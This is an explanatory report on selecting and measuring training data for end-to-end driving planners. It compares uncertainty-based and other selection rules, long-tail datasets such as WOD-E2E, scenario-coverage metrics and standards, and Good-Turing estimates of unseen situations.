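Adding up to 2,000 high-entropy clips made the planner worse than adding none, and even 8,000 were slightly less useful than 1,000 random clips. At 4,000 clips, random selection beat entropy selection by 6.9 points. The standard deviation between training runs was below 0.6, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. MOSAIC's lead over feature diversity is less certain because it was only 0.6 points at 4,000 clips, with two training runs for each rule.

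Most of the difference between selecting clips by entropy and selecting them at random came from how often the planner left the road. The base planner stayed in the drivable area in 83.9% of scenes. Adding 4,000 random clips raised this to 90.5%, while adding 4,000 high-entropy clips raised it only to 85.1%.

On Navtrain, entropy also scored below random choice at every budget, but always by less than a point. With 1,600 added clips, entropy reached 87.75, random choice 88.62 and MOSAIC 90.18. Choosing by entropy may therefore do the most harm when the pool still contains all the trivial scenes. However, the two experiments also differed in training. To save computation on OpenScene, the researchers trained the planner only to imitate human trajectories, without the usual training on rule scores such as collisions.

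### How MOSAIC divides the budget

MOSAIC first splits the pool into clusters, here the cities of Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore and Las Vegas, then ranks the clips in each cluster by the base planner's EPDMS. The paper is inconsistent about the order. Its description of the method puts the highest-scoring clips first, but its account of an experiment without clusters puts the lowest first. Starting with the lowest would make more sense, because the planner handles those clips worst.

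For each city, the researchers then continued training the base planner briefly, once with 200 of the city's clips and once with 400. They fitted a curve to the two improvements:

gain(n) = a · (1 − e^(−n/τ))

Here n is the number of clips added, a is the most that the city's clips could contribute, and τ determines how quickly the gain levels off. If 200 clips add 3 points and 400 add 5, then a is 9 and τ is 493. If 400 clips add 5.5 points instead, a doubles to 18. Two measurements determine both parameters exactly, so half a point of noise can change the forecast a great deal, and there is no further data to check the curve against.

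Finally, MOSAIC adds one clip at a time from whichever city has the largest predicted gain for the next clip. On OpenScene, it took its first few hundred clips from Boston and Singapore. It then took most of its clips from Pittsburgh, where the predicted gains levelled off more slowly, until that city's clips ran out after about 3,700 selections. It chose clips from Las Vegas last because their predicted gain was the smallest.

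This procedure assumes that the gains from different cities add up. On Navtrain, the sum overestimated the combined gain for most budgets, by as much as 1.5 points. The method still worked when the researchers replaced the cities with six clusters based on captions that a vision-language model wrote for the clips. A planner trained on 2,400 clips chosen this way matched one trained on all 4,141. Chameleon did worse than random choice with the caption clusters.

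MOSAIC also used information that the entropy rule did not. Calculating EPDMS requires a map and the positions of other road users, so someone has to label the whole pool before MOSAIC can rank it. Dimlioglu and colleagues tried three cheaper signals, including the planner's error in imitating the human driver, but none produced a similar ranking. Up to 800 Navtrain clips, the ranking alone did about as well as the full method, so most of the gain at small budgets came from these labels. The training runs for the curves also take time. For the same total computation, other rules did better than MOSAIC at small budgets, but at the largest budget MOSAIC matched feature diversity with 16% less computation.

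A developer would learn little from MOSAIC's choices about which situations are missing. The curves indicate that Pittsburgh's clips keep improving the planner for longer than the other cities' clips do, but they don't show whether the reason is Pittsburgh's hills, bridges or drivers.

### Why high entropy can be a bad guide

The experiment did not isolate why selecting by entropy did worse. One plausible cause is that some entropy comes from a junction having several exits, and another recording of a familiar junction will not reduce it. Another is that the entropy rule counts similar trajectories separately, so it favours easy roads with many nearly identical straight paths.

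Redundancy could matter as much. The clips come from about 1,250 drives, some of them 50 minutes long. A car that waits at a busy junction for two minutes produces 12 almost identical clips with similar entropy. If one is selected, the other 11 probably are too, because the software ranked the pool with the base planner and never updated the scores. Selecting for feature diversity would take one of the 12 and then favor clips that differ from it, which may explain part of its success.

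Averaging over a clip also hides short events. If the entropy jumps from 3 to 6 for one second while a cyclist swerves, only two of the clip's 20 frames are affected and the average is 3.3, so the clip ranks below one with a constant 3.5. Some high-entropy clips may also be noisy, for example because the recorded driver pulled over for a reason the cameras did not capture. Training on such a clip teaches the planner to pull over without a reason.

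A change in the mix of training data might explain why the planner got worse than it had been before, which the factors above do not fully account for. When the researchers added 2,000 high-entropy clips to the 1,000 random ones, two thirds of the training set came from scenes where the base planner's output had high entropy, and the share of ordinary driving shrank. Choosing half of the added clips at random would test this explanation. Limiting the number of clips from each drive, and scoring the pool again after every few hundred selections, would test the effect of redundancy.

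Dimlioglu and colleagues also leave the hypothesis about epistemic uncertainty open, because they selected clips by trajectory entropy, which comes from a single network, and not by disagreement within an ensemble. Wintel and colleagues suggest that the spread of EnDfuser's trajectories can reveal biases in its training data, but they used the spread for braking and not to choose scenes for retraining the planner.

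The researchers also did not report results for rare situations alone, which a developer concerned with those situations would want alongside the overall score. If rare situations make up 1% of the test scenes and a selection rule raises the score on them from 30 to 70, the overall score rises by only 0.4 points. Training on the high-entropy clips could have brought such an improvement and still produced an overall score almost seven points lower in the comparison, because of the other 99% of scenes.

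### Selection that helped a planner

Other researchers have had better results with rules that are partly based on uncertainty. In *ActiveAD*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2024) wanted to reduce the cost of labelling. To train planners such as VAD, people have to draw boxes around other road users and outline the lanes, whereas data on the car's own path, its speed and the weather are almost free. They treated the 700 training scenes of nuScenes as unlabelled and chose 70 to label. They then trained a small version of VAD on the labelled scenes, used it to choose 70 more, and repeated this step once, ending with 210 scenes, or 30% of the data.

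No trained planner existed yet when they chose the first 70 scenes, so they relied on the weather, time of day, manoeuvre and speed already known for each scene. The pool had 491 dry daytime scenes, 125 rainy daytime scenes, 71 dry night scenes and 13 rainy night scenes. They made each category's share proportional to the square root of its size, which gave 34, 17, 13 and 6 scenes. A random draw would have included about one rainy night scene on average. Within each category, they balanced manoeuvres in the same way and then chose scenes with a range of speeds.

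Later rounds of selection used the sum of three scores, each scaled from 0 to 1. The first is the average distance between the planned path and the path the human drove. The second rises when the planned path comes close to the predicted path of another road user. The third is the entropy of the predicted movements of road users within 3 metres, with more weight given to the closest. Much of this entropy is probably aleatoric because it reflects uncertainty about what other people will do. The sum does not include the planner's uncertainty about its own path.

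When the network was trained on 210 selected scenes, its plans were on average 0.68 metres from the human path, with a collision rate of 0.21%. With 210 random scenes the figures were 0.78 metres and 0.37%, and with all 700 scenes they were 0.70 metres and 0.25%. It is unclear whether the entropy term helped. Including it lowered the collision rate from 0.26% to 0.21% with 210 scenes but raised it from 0.35% to 0.39% with 140. The drop with 210 scenes amounts to two or three collisions in a test set of about 5,000 planned moments.

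Lu and colleagues reported results for overtaking, a less common manoeuvre that appeared in only 33 of the 700 training scenes. In overtaking scenes, the error was 0.85 metres with the selected data, 1.05 with randomly chosen data and 0.84 with all the data. The square-root rule had put ten overtaking scenes into the initial 70, where a random draw would have included about three, so the improvement over random selection may come more from that rule than from the planner's calculations. The rule also works only for categories that someone has defined.

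All these tests were open-loop, and distance from the human path poorly predicts closed-loop driving. The 210 scenes were also far too few to train VAD to detect other road users and predict their movements. *ActiveAD* therefore provides evidence that developers can label fewer scenes without doing much worse on these planning measures, but hardly any about uncertainty. Later work, such as *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), also selects key frames within each chosen clip, because a clip may repeat the same simple scene many times.

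### Rare vehicles and ambiguous ones

The best evidence on ensembles comes from a different task, detecting vehicles in LiDAR data. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo (2022) trained detectors on 10% of the Waymo Open Dataset and searched the other 90% for vehicles worth labelling. Each selection rule could pick 1,268 vehicles, about 3% of those available. They then counted how many picks were longer than 7 metres, because large vehicles are known to be scarce in the data.

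One rule selected data by how much five separately trained detectors disagreed about whether a vehicle was there. Another kept only disputed vehicles that were within 50 metres and had more than 200 LiDAR points on them. This filter was meant to remove aleatoric uncertainty, because a distant or mostly hidden vehicle is ambiguous however many similar examples the detector has seen. A third rule used a normalising flow to find vehicles with low density in the detector's feature space. The last column of the table gives detection quality after retraining, measured by average precision, where 1 is perfect.

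| Rule | Large vehicles among the picks | Average precision, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% | 0.873 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 13.7% | 0.869 |
| Disagreement, ambiguous cases removed | 24.6% | 0.886 |
| Low feature density | 30.6% | 0.882 |

Choosing data by disagreement found five times as many large vehicles as random choice, but the retrained detector was no better overall until the ambiguous cases were removed. This supports the idea that high uncertainty has two sources and that only one of them is useful for choosing data. The researchers also tried an unrealistic rule that used the true labels to pick the detector's worst mistakes. It reached only 0.865 and did slightly worse than random choice on large vehicles (0.341 against 0.355), so selecting whatever a model gets wrong can also waste labels.

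A lorry reflects more LiDAR points than a car at the same distance, so the filter's 200-point requirement raises the share of large vehicles even if the number of points is unrelated to rarity. The better average precision is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on that count.

Applying the same idea to a planner is harder. Jiang and colleagues could identify the main causes of ambiguity and measure them with two thresholds. Junctions are a major cause of ambiguity in planning, but filtering them out would also remove the unfamiliar ones. An ensemble whose members predict variances could in principle separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Planning would be a good place to test this, but none of these studies did.

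Density had a different weakness in that it could not distinguish unusual objects from unusual labeling mistakes. The objects that the flow ranked as rarest in the dataset included flatbed trailers and a motorcycle underneath a trailer, but also wrongly drawn boxes. A person therefore has to check the list before anyone trains on it.

### How Waymo arrived at 0.03%

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset of long-tail situations for end-to-end driving using hand-written rules and a multimodal language model, rather than a planner's uncertainty. The rules used labels that Waymo's software assigns automatically, such as the positions and tracks of other road users, to find situations in categories such as construction, pedestrians, cut-ins and debris. Examples include a cyclist losing control nearby, a uniformed person directing traffic and a car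 with an open door on a narrow road. For a category called "Spotlight", Waymo used Google's language model Gemini to search for unusual objects.

In a case study, the researchers applied the search to 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. It returned 6,888 miles, or 0.11%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of the results, which leaves roughly 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total. The paper repeatedly gives the frequency as "less than 0.03%", although the frequency calculated from its numbers is 0.032%.

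This percentage, also used in the false-alarm example in the previous section, is the share of driving that the rules found and the reviewers accepted as unusual, not the share of all driving that is unusual. The reviewers did not check the other 6.38 million miles, so nobody knows how many unusual situations the search missed. They could have estimated this by checking a random sample of those miles. If three of 10,000 sampled miles had been unusual, about 1,900 of the 6.38 million would be, and the true share would be nearly twice as high. The percentage also depends on where Waymo drives and on what its reviewers consider unusual.

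The finished dataset, WOD-E2E, has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. (The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, but 4,021 times 20 seconds is about 22 hours.) To show that these segments are rarer than those in other datasets, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate their rarity from 0 to 100 using the front camera images. The most extreme 10% of WOD-E2E averaged around 93, and the dataset scored higher than all the others throughout.

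This score is a doubtful measure of rarity. The prompt defined its four levels by complexity and risk as well as long-tail factors, which mixes two of the meanings of "edge case", so a crowded junction can score highly just for being difficult. Gemini also had no data on how often each scene occurs on the road, and the researchers did not compare its scores with frequencies in Waymo's logs. Since a Gemini model had helped to find some of the scenes, a high score from another Gemini model partly reflects similarity in what the two rate as unusual. The human review is better evidence, though reviewers also judge by what seems unusual to them.

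Raters gave three possible trajectories for each scene up to 10 points each. A plan close enough to one of them receives its points, and a plan farther away receives fewer, but never less than 4. A plan that turns right where every rated trajectory turns left therefore still scores 4. The submitted planners that the paper describes scored between 7.54 and 7.99. Fine-tuning a baseline planner on the new training segments raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22 on similar scenes. We can't tell how much of this small gain came from choosing unusual segments without a second planner fine-tuned on equally many ordinary ones.

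### A German set and the planners that tried it

Wagner and colleagues collected the thousand scenarios in KITScenes LongTail largely by choosing where and when to drive. They recorded for two years from late 2023 in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest, on routes with many construction zones and junctions. They then filtered the recordings for accidents, road closures and bad weather. To decide what else counted as long-tail, they ranked categories in nuScenes by frequency and took those outside the most common 80%. Night scenes qualified because only about 12% of nuScenes was recorded at night. They also included some ordinary junctions to test whether planners follow instructions.

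They scored each plan by its similarity to several reference trajectories. A plan like the expert's gets 10 points, one at the wrong speed gets 7, and one that is reasonable but ignores the instruction gets 4. A plan that leaves the road gets 1, and one that crashes gets 0. A plan that resembles none of the references gets 3.5. Uncomfortable movements lower the score by up to 2 points.

| Planner | Mean score | Median score |
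|---|---|---|
| Epona | 2.74 | 2.5 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 2.5 |
| UniAD | 3.29 | 3.5 |
| DMAD | 3.52 | 3.5 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 3.5 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 3.5 |

The medians are more informative than the means because they show that, even for Alpamayo 2, at least half of the plans scored no higher than a plan that matches none of the references. The score is only a rough guide to actual driving, since its correlation with closed-loop driving scores was 0.59 on simulated scenarios.

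All the planners had been trained on other data, so the test shows that these scenes are hard for them but not which scenes their training data lacked. None of the studies discussed here used KITScenes LongTail or WOD-E2E to test a selection rule, though both would suit the purpose. A developer could mix the 4,021 Waymo segments into a much larger number of ordinary ones and count how many of the Waymo segments an uncertainty score ranks near the top. This would show, without any retraining, whether the score finds the situations that human reviewers picked out.

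### Recordings that the fleet selects

Cars produce too much data to upload it all, so some of the selection has to happen on board. The car can keep the last few seconds in memory and save them only if a trigger fires, such as hard braking or the driver taking over from the automated system. When a person is driving, the planner can also run in the background, and the software can save the moments when the planner's path differs from the person's. *ActiveAD* uses the same comparison with the human path, so this method would also collect many harmless differences in timing.

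A takeover is valuable because it comes from a person who was watching the road. But people also take over to change the route or because they are impatient with a slow car. If drivers take over once every 50 miles, a million miles contain 20,000 takeovers. Even if 300 of those miles were unusual and each led to a takeover, they would account for only 1.5% of the saved clips. Choosing clips by takeover also misses situations that the car handled acceptably but that were absent from the training data, and it can't work in robotaxis with nobody at the wheel.

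Waymo describes an automated "Critic" that looks for undesirable driving by its driverless cars on the road and in simulation. According to the company, it examines millions of road miles every week and tens of billions of simulated ones, and evaluates safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness and comfort. Engineers can then concentrate on the most complex cases. Waymo argues that without such a critic, its driving system would risk being the only check on its own performance.

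Waymo is describing its own product and gives no figures for how much bad driving the Critic finds or how often it is wrong. As described, the Critic evaluates how the car drove, so it would probably not flag an unfamiliar scene that the car passed through without trouble. It could also overlook bad driving in situations absent from its training data. If Waymo trained the Critic and the driving system on recordings from the same fleet, their training data may lack many of the same situations.

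## Defining and counting driving situations

Waymo's reviewers could count the unusual miles they had accepted, but not the kinds of situation that were still missing, because nobody has a complete list of those. Coverage is the percentage of situations on some list that a dataset contains, so whoever writes the list strongly influences the result.

### Four kinds of list

| How developers make the list | Example of one entry | Coverage |
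|---|---|---|
| Conditions of the operational design domain | Rain | Conditions found / conditions listed |
| Layers of a scene | Motorway, roadworks, lorry ahead, fog | Combinations found / combinations possible |
| Scenario categories with parameters | Cut-in, 20 to 30 metres ahead, 5 to 10 km/h slower | Cells found / cells defined |
| Clusters in a network's features | Cluster 317 | Clusters with at least m clips / all clusters |

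The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. Developers divide it into factors such as road type or lighting, and give each factor a few values. ISO 34503 provides a vocabulary for these factors and values, and ISO 34504 lists corresponding tags. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) suggests using these tags to count what a dataset contains.

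Dividing the elements of a driving situation into layers keeps people from leaving whole areas off a list. PEGASUS, a German research project that ended in 2019, used six layers: the road, its fixed equipment such as signs, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. ISO 34502 starts instead from what could disrupt a safe drive: problems with perception, the behaviour of other traffic, and disturbances to vehicle control, such as a gust of wind.

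A scenario category such as "cut-in" covers infinitely many cases, because the gap and the speeds can take any value. Developers therefore divide each parameter into intervals and treat each combination of intervals as a cell. Three parameters with ten intervals each give 1,000 cells, and with 20 intervals each they give 8,000. De Gelder and colleagues found 2,992 cut-ins in a large set of motorway recordings. Even if each fell into a different cell, they would cover about 37% of the 8,000 cells.

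Software can group scenes into clusters by the similarity of their features in a network, so people don't have to define the situations. But if the software forms the clusters from the training data, coverage is always 100%, because every cluster contains training data. Developers have to cluster a larger pool, such as everything the fleet has recorded, and then count how many clusters have scenes in the training set. The review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that such clusters represent the possible scenarios well only if the chosen features are complete.

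### Counting tags on German motorways

De Gelder and colleagues wanted a metric that gives a percentage and can reach 100% in practice, which rules out counting kilometres. Their main formula combines scenario categories C with tags L:

coverage(n) = Σ_L Σ_C min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

N(L, C) is the number of recorded scenarios in category C that have tag L, and n is the number the developer wants for each pair of category and tag. Suppose there is one category with two tags, n is 10, and the counts are 25 and 4. The 25 counts only as 10, so the surplus of common scenarios does not make up for the shortage of rare ones, and coverage is (10 + 4)/20, or 70%.

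They applied the formula to highD, a dataset of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the car under study, and used ten categories and 18 tags. Each of the 180 pairs of tag and category had at least ten scenarios, so coverage(10) was 100%. Coverage(100), calculated from the published counts, is 96.6%. This is an average over all 180 pairs, so it barely reflects the nine pairs that have fewer than 100 scenarios. Eight of those nine involve a lane change by the car under study. There are only 13 cases, for instance, in which it merged into an occupied lane while a nearby vehicle changed lanes to the left.

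None of the 18 tags describes weather, light or road layout, so the 100% would be the same if the drones had flown only in clear daylight.

Three other metrics measure how completely the categories cover the recordings. About 75% of moments belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, no other vehicle was doing anything on the list, and adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would have raised the figure to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues warn that two categories, "on a motorway" and "not on a motorway", would also give 100% coverage without capturing anything of interest. Falsely detected scenarios also raise this kind of coverage.

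They also calculated what share of the surrounding vehicles had a main role in at least one scenario, and for how much of their time nearby. The share was 100% for vehicles in the same lane and up to 10 metres ahead, but lower for larger areas. Vehicles two lanes away had no main role in any category. Waymo's example of a vehicle that cuts across three lanes could begin there, so the low percentage in this case suggests that a category is missing.

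### Every pair and almost no combination

Suppose a developer describes driving with 20 factors, each with five values. That makes 100 values, and five clips could contain them all, because each clip has one value for every factor. The number of complete combinations is

5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³

Between these extremes, the developer can count pairs of values, such as "snow" with "roundabout". The 20 factors form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and each pair of factors has 25 possible pairs of values, which makes 4,750 pairs of values. Each of the five clips contains 190 of them, so together the clips cover all the values but at most 20% of the pairs. Fifty carefully designed clips are enough to cover all 4,750 pairs, but they contain only about one in two trillion of the complete combinations.

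| What the developer counts | Number on the list | Covered by 50 well-chosen clips |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 100 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 4,750 | 100% |
| Triples of values | 142,500 | At most 40% |
| Complete combinations | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 0.00000000005% |

Many combinations are impossible, like heavy rain on a dry road, and many others differ only in ways that don't affect driving. But even if only one in a thousand mattered, a fleet that recorded a new one every second would need about 3,000 years to record them all.

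Whether pairs are enough depends on how many factors must coincide for the network to fail. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST found that most faults in ordinary software depend on only one or two. There is less reason to expect this of a network that combines thousands of pixels. If a planner fails only when a low sun, a wet road and a white lorry occur together, a dataset can contain every pair of these conditions without containing a scene that has all three.

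Covering a pair once, such as snow at a roundabout, is also less useful in training than in testing. A single test may be enough to expose a failure, but a single training clip has almost no effect.

Combinations are nevertheless a good way to find gaps in lists written by experts. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, a document from the French transport ministry, combines descriptors to find where the scenario lists behind the EU's automated driving rules are insufficient. One combination it highlights is high speed with obstructed vision, which most people would consider critical.

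### The same data with four percentages

A dataset recorded entirely on city streets might include day and night clips of clear weather, rain and fog, but only daytime clips of snow.

| List | Categories | Found in the data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, rain, fog, snow | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| The same four, by day and by night | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Snow or no snow, by day and by night | 4 | 3 | 75% |
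| The eight above, in cities, on country roads and on motorways | 24 | 7 | 29% |

Merging day and night raises coverage to 100%, because snowy nights are no longer a separate category. Merging clear weather, rain and fog lowers it to 75%, because the missing snowy nights now make up a quarter of the list instead of an eighth. Splitting well-filled categories and merging empty ones can therefore raise the percentage. WOD-E2E covers 100% of its own list, because it contains clips of all eleven categories.

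Developers can limit such effects by fixing the list of categories before they look at the data, or by weighting each category by how often it occurs on the road. Weighting would make most ways of splitting a category harmless, but it requires the frequency of each category and a separate estimate of the missing mass, which is the total frequency of the categories that nobody has yet observed.

### Coverage inside the network

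Programmers measure how thoroughly they have tested ordinary software by counting the lines of code that the tests run. This is nearly useless for a neural network, since almost every image runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore counted neurons, the network's individual computing units:

neuron coverage = neurons with an output above t for at least one input / all neurons

The threshold t can be set freely. In three networks that recognise handwritten digits, the full test set of 10,000 images activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. Researchers later applied the idea to driving networks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a method that transforms road images step by step and searches for changes that activate more neurons.

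High neuron coverage can be very easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons, and its own experiments still found corner cases after coverage had reached 100%. As with the 20 factors, a set of images can activate each of 1,000 neurons at least once and still produce only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns of activity.

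Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested in 2020 whether raising neuron coverage leads to better tests. They altered images to make a network fail, and added a term that rewarded activating more neurons. The sets with higher coverage revealed fewer faults, looked less natural and led the network to give a narrower range of answers. This is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence about using it to choose among real recordings, since nobody altered those to activate particular neurons. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already reported the finding its title states. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) was more favourable, finding that neuron-based metrics and other metrics can complement each other.

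Some refinements are closer to the search for missing situations. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a method that records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides this range into k sections and counts the sections that the test inputs reach. If the range is 0 to 10, k is 5 and the test outputs are 1, 3, 3.5 and 9, they reach three of the five sections. A variant called neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside the range, such as 12. It would also count units that stay at zero throughout training but become active in a new scene, where they can make networks disagree.

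Surprise adequacy compares each test input with the training data directly. Kim and Feldt (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, argue that a good test input should be surprising, but not too surprising. The software records the outputs of chosen neurons for each training image and does the same for the new input. It then estimates how probable the new outputs are given the old ones, or measures the distance between them, much like the detectors based on feature distance. To turn this into coverage, it divides the range of surprise values into k intervals:

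surprise coverage = intervals that contain at least one test input / k

If the range from 0 to 10 is split into five equal intervals, inputs with surprise values of 0.5, 1.2, 3.1 and 9 fall into three of them, so surprise coverage is 60%. But if a flooded road and an overturned lorry both have a surprise value of 9, including both in a test set gives the same coverage as including only one. Surprise coverage therefore measures whether a test set includes inputs at different distances from the training data, not how many different unfamiliar situations it includes.

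Surprise adequacy can also take too much computation. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022) reports that the camera maker Axis Communications compared it with other metrics and chose one of the others, partly because calculating surprise adequacy did not scale to the size of the company's dataset.

### Situations that the developers do not know about

The safety standard ISO 21448 does not require a list of everything. It deals with hazards that occur although nothing is broken, for example when a system works as designed but cannot handle an uncommon road sign. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) divides scenarios into four areas:

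| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

"Known" here means known to the developers, not to the network. Developers may know that horses sometimes run onto motorways but have no recording of it. The training data may also contain a thousand clips of a hazardous situation that no developer has noticed. At best, an uncertainty score responds to what is missing from the data, so it can help discover the unknown situations in Area 3 only if they are also missing from the data.

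For Area 2, developers test the scenarios they know, change the system or restrict its use, and evaluate the remaining risk. The hazardous scenarios in Area 3 are unknown, so developers cannot test them individually and have to evaluate their residual risk as a whole. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft that preceded the standard, gives the example of a developer who could use traffic statistics to set a reasonable number of kilometres per accident. It also mentions long vehicle tests, simulation and monitoring of cars in use.

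The standard leaves the number to the developer. A footnote to the EU's rules gives a figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress that this is only an example and that a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice.

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is the first and is still current. ISO lists it as due for revision, and work on a draft of the next edition began in July 2026.

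UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, requires a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The standard prescribes topics the argument must address, but not the form it must take. The third edition, published in March 2023, added lorries and gave a more precise definition of one form of safety performance indicator, a measurement that can show a claim in the safety case is wrong.

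Such an indicator can reveal an unknown situation without anyone describing it in advance. Suppose a developer claims that the car will meet at most one obstacle it cannot classify per 100,000 miles. If it meets ten in the first 100,000 miles, the claim is probably false, and the ten recordings show which situations to investigate. The indicator counts only difficulties that the car detects, so it misses cases where the planner misjudges an object with high confidence.

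### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and its manufacturer must show by simulation, track tests and road trials that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The forum adopted matching rules under two international agreements, one of them as UN Regulation No. 185.

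That regulation is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect after about a month, but under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the countries concerned have six months to object. It will count as adopted, and enter into force, unless more than a fifth of them object. This is consistent with the January 2027 date a UN official gave in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

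Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's paragraphs on coverage, which require manufacturers to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD stands for operational design domain. Assessors then check whether the combined tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads cover enough to support the manufacturer's claims. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage and describes the rules as confirming its approach. None of the quoted paragraphs sets a target percentage or prescribes a list of categories, so a manufacturer could choose both.

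How strict this is will depend on the assessors and on a guidance document that was still under review in September 2026. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to meeting minutes in *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission proposes to judge coverage by the operating environment, the system's driving skills, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, none of which it considers enough on its own. A related GlobalAutoRegs entry encourages manufacturers to justify how many scenarios they chose, but its revised text no longer refers to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

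The drafters also had to decide what belongs on a list. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The drafters postponed the decision.

### What counts as one situation for a network

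Using most of these lists requires identifying the objects in a scene and describing what they are doing, which an end-to-end network does not have to do. Developers can have people or a separate detector label the recordings, but the coverage figure then depends on what those people or that detector can identify. A detector with no category for an overturned lorry might miss it, and the software would then file the clip under "no vehicle ahead".

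Even perfect labels can divide driving situations differently than the network does. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign from a construction site, TransFuser++ went from driving badly to failing completely. A list with one entry for construction sites would count both versions as the same situation. By contrast, a list of objects would give the harmless hot-air balloon over a motorway its own entry.

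One could instead define situations by what the network learns from them. Two groups of clips would belong to the same situation if training on one made the network drive better in the other. Suppose a planner is off by an average of 2 metres at roundabouts at dusk. Adding 500 training clips of roundabouts in daylight reduces this error to 1.1 metres, while adding 500 clips of straight roads at dusk reduces it only to 1.9. For this planner, roundabouts at dusk would then belong with roundabouts in daylight rather than with straight roads at dusk. MOSAIC's trial runs measured something similar for whole cities, but they recorded each city's effect on the overall score rather than on each of the other cities.

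This definition works for finding useful training data, but it requires many training runs. With 1,000 groups of clips, it takes 1,000 runs to see how each group affects the others. It also needs at least a few clips from every group to measure the error, so it cannot reveal a situation that nobody has recorded.

The length of a situation is just as uncertain. De Gelder and colleagues count a five-second cut-in as one scenario. At ten images a second, it is also 50 separate inputs for a network that steers from single images, and only three of them may be difficult. If the dataset contains many cut-ins but hardly any images of the moment when the other car's wheel crosses the line, a count of scenarios would not show that shortage.

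Lists based on neurons or clusters don't need human labels, but they change whenever developers retrain the network. If coverage rises from 80 to 90% after an update, the new recordings may have filled some gaps, or the new network may group the same scenes differently. Developers could keep the percentages comparable by always counting with the same old network, but that network may distinguish different situations from the one driving the car.

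## Estimating what has never been seen

The rare entries in a list of driving situations give a clue to how much the list is missing. If a fleet has recorded every kind of situation on its list hundreds of times, the next drive will probably bring nothing new, but if half of the kinds appeared only once, the fleet has probably yet to encounter many others.

### Categories seen exactly once

Alan Turing found a way to turn this clue into a number during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a developer has n observations, and N₁ categories occurred exactly once among them, the Good-Turing estimate is

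missing mass ≈ N₁ / n

Suppose the developer has sorted 10,000 clips, and 50 categories contain only one clip each. The estimate is 50/10,000, or 0.5%, so about one in 200 further clips from the same kind of driving should belong to a category that isn't on the list.

This works because a new clip from the road is in nearly the same position as a clip removed at random from the 10,000. The removed clip's category is missing from the other 9,999 only if it was the only clip in that category, which is true of 50 of the 10,000 clips. The new clip should therefore also have a chance of about 50 in 10,000 of belonging to an unseen category.

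The standard error is roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂) / n, where N₂ is the number of categories seen exactly twice. If there are 25 such categories, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, and the true missing mass is probably between 0.3% and 0.7%.

As with coverage, the result depends on how finely the developer divides the clips:

| Categories used for the same 10,000 clips | Seen exactly once | Estimated missing mass |
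|---|---|---|
| One category, "driving" | 0 | 0% |
| Coarse categories | 10 | 0.1% |
| Fine categories | 50 | 0.5% |
| Every clip a category of its own | 10,000 | 100% |

Every row uses the same drives. If the developer files a cyclist with a ladder and a cyclist towing a trailer, each seen once, under "cyclist", the number of categories seen only once falls by two. Both 0.1% and 0.5% can be correct, because each is the chance of meeting something missing from a different list.

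The estimate also doesn't show how many categories are missing or how many of them are dangerous. A missing mass of 0.5% could consist of 5,000 categories that each occur once in a million clips, or of 50,000 that each occur once in ten million.

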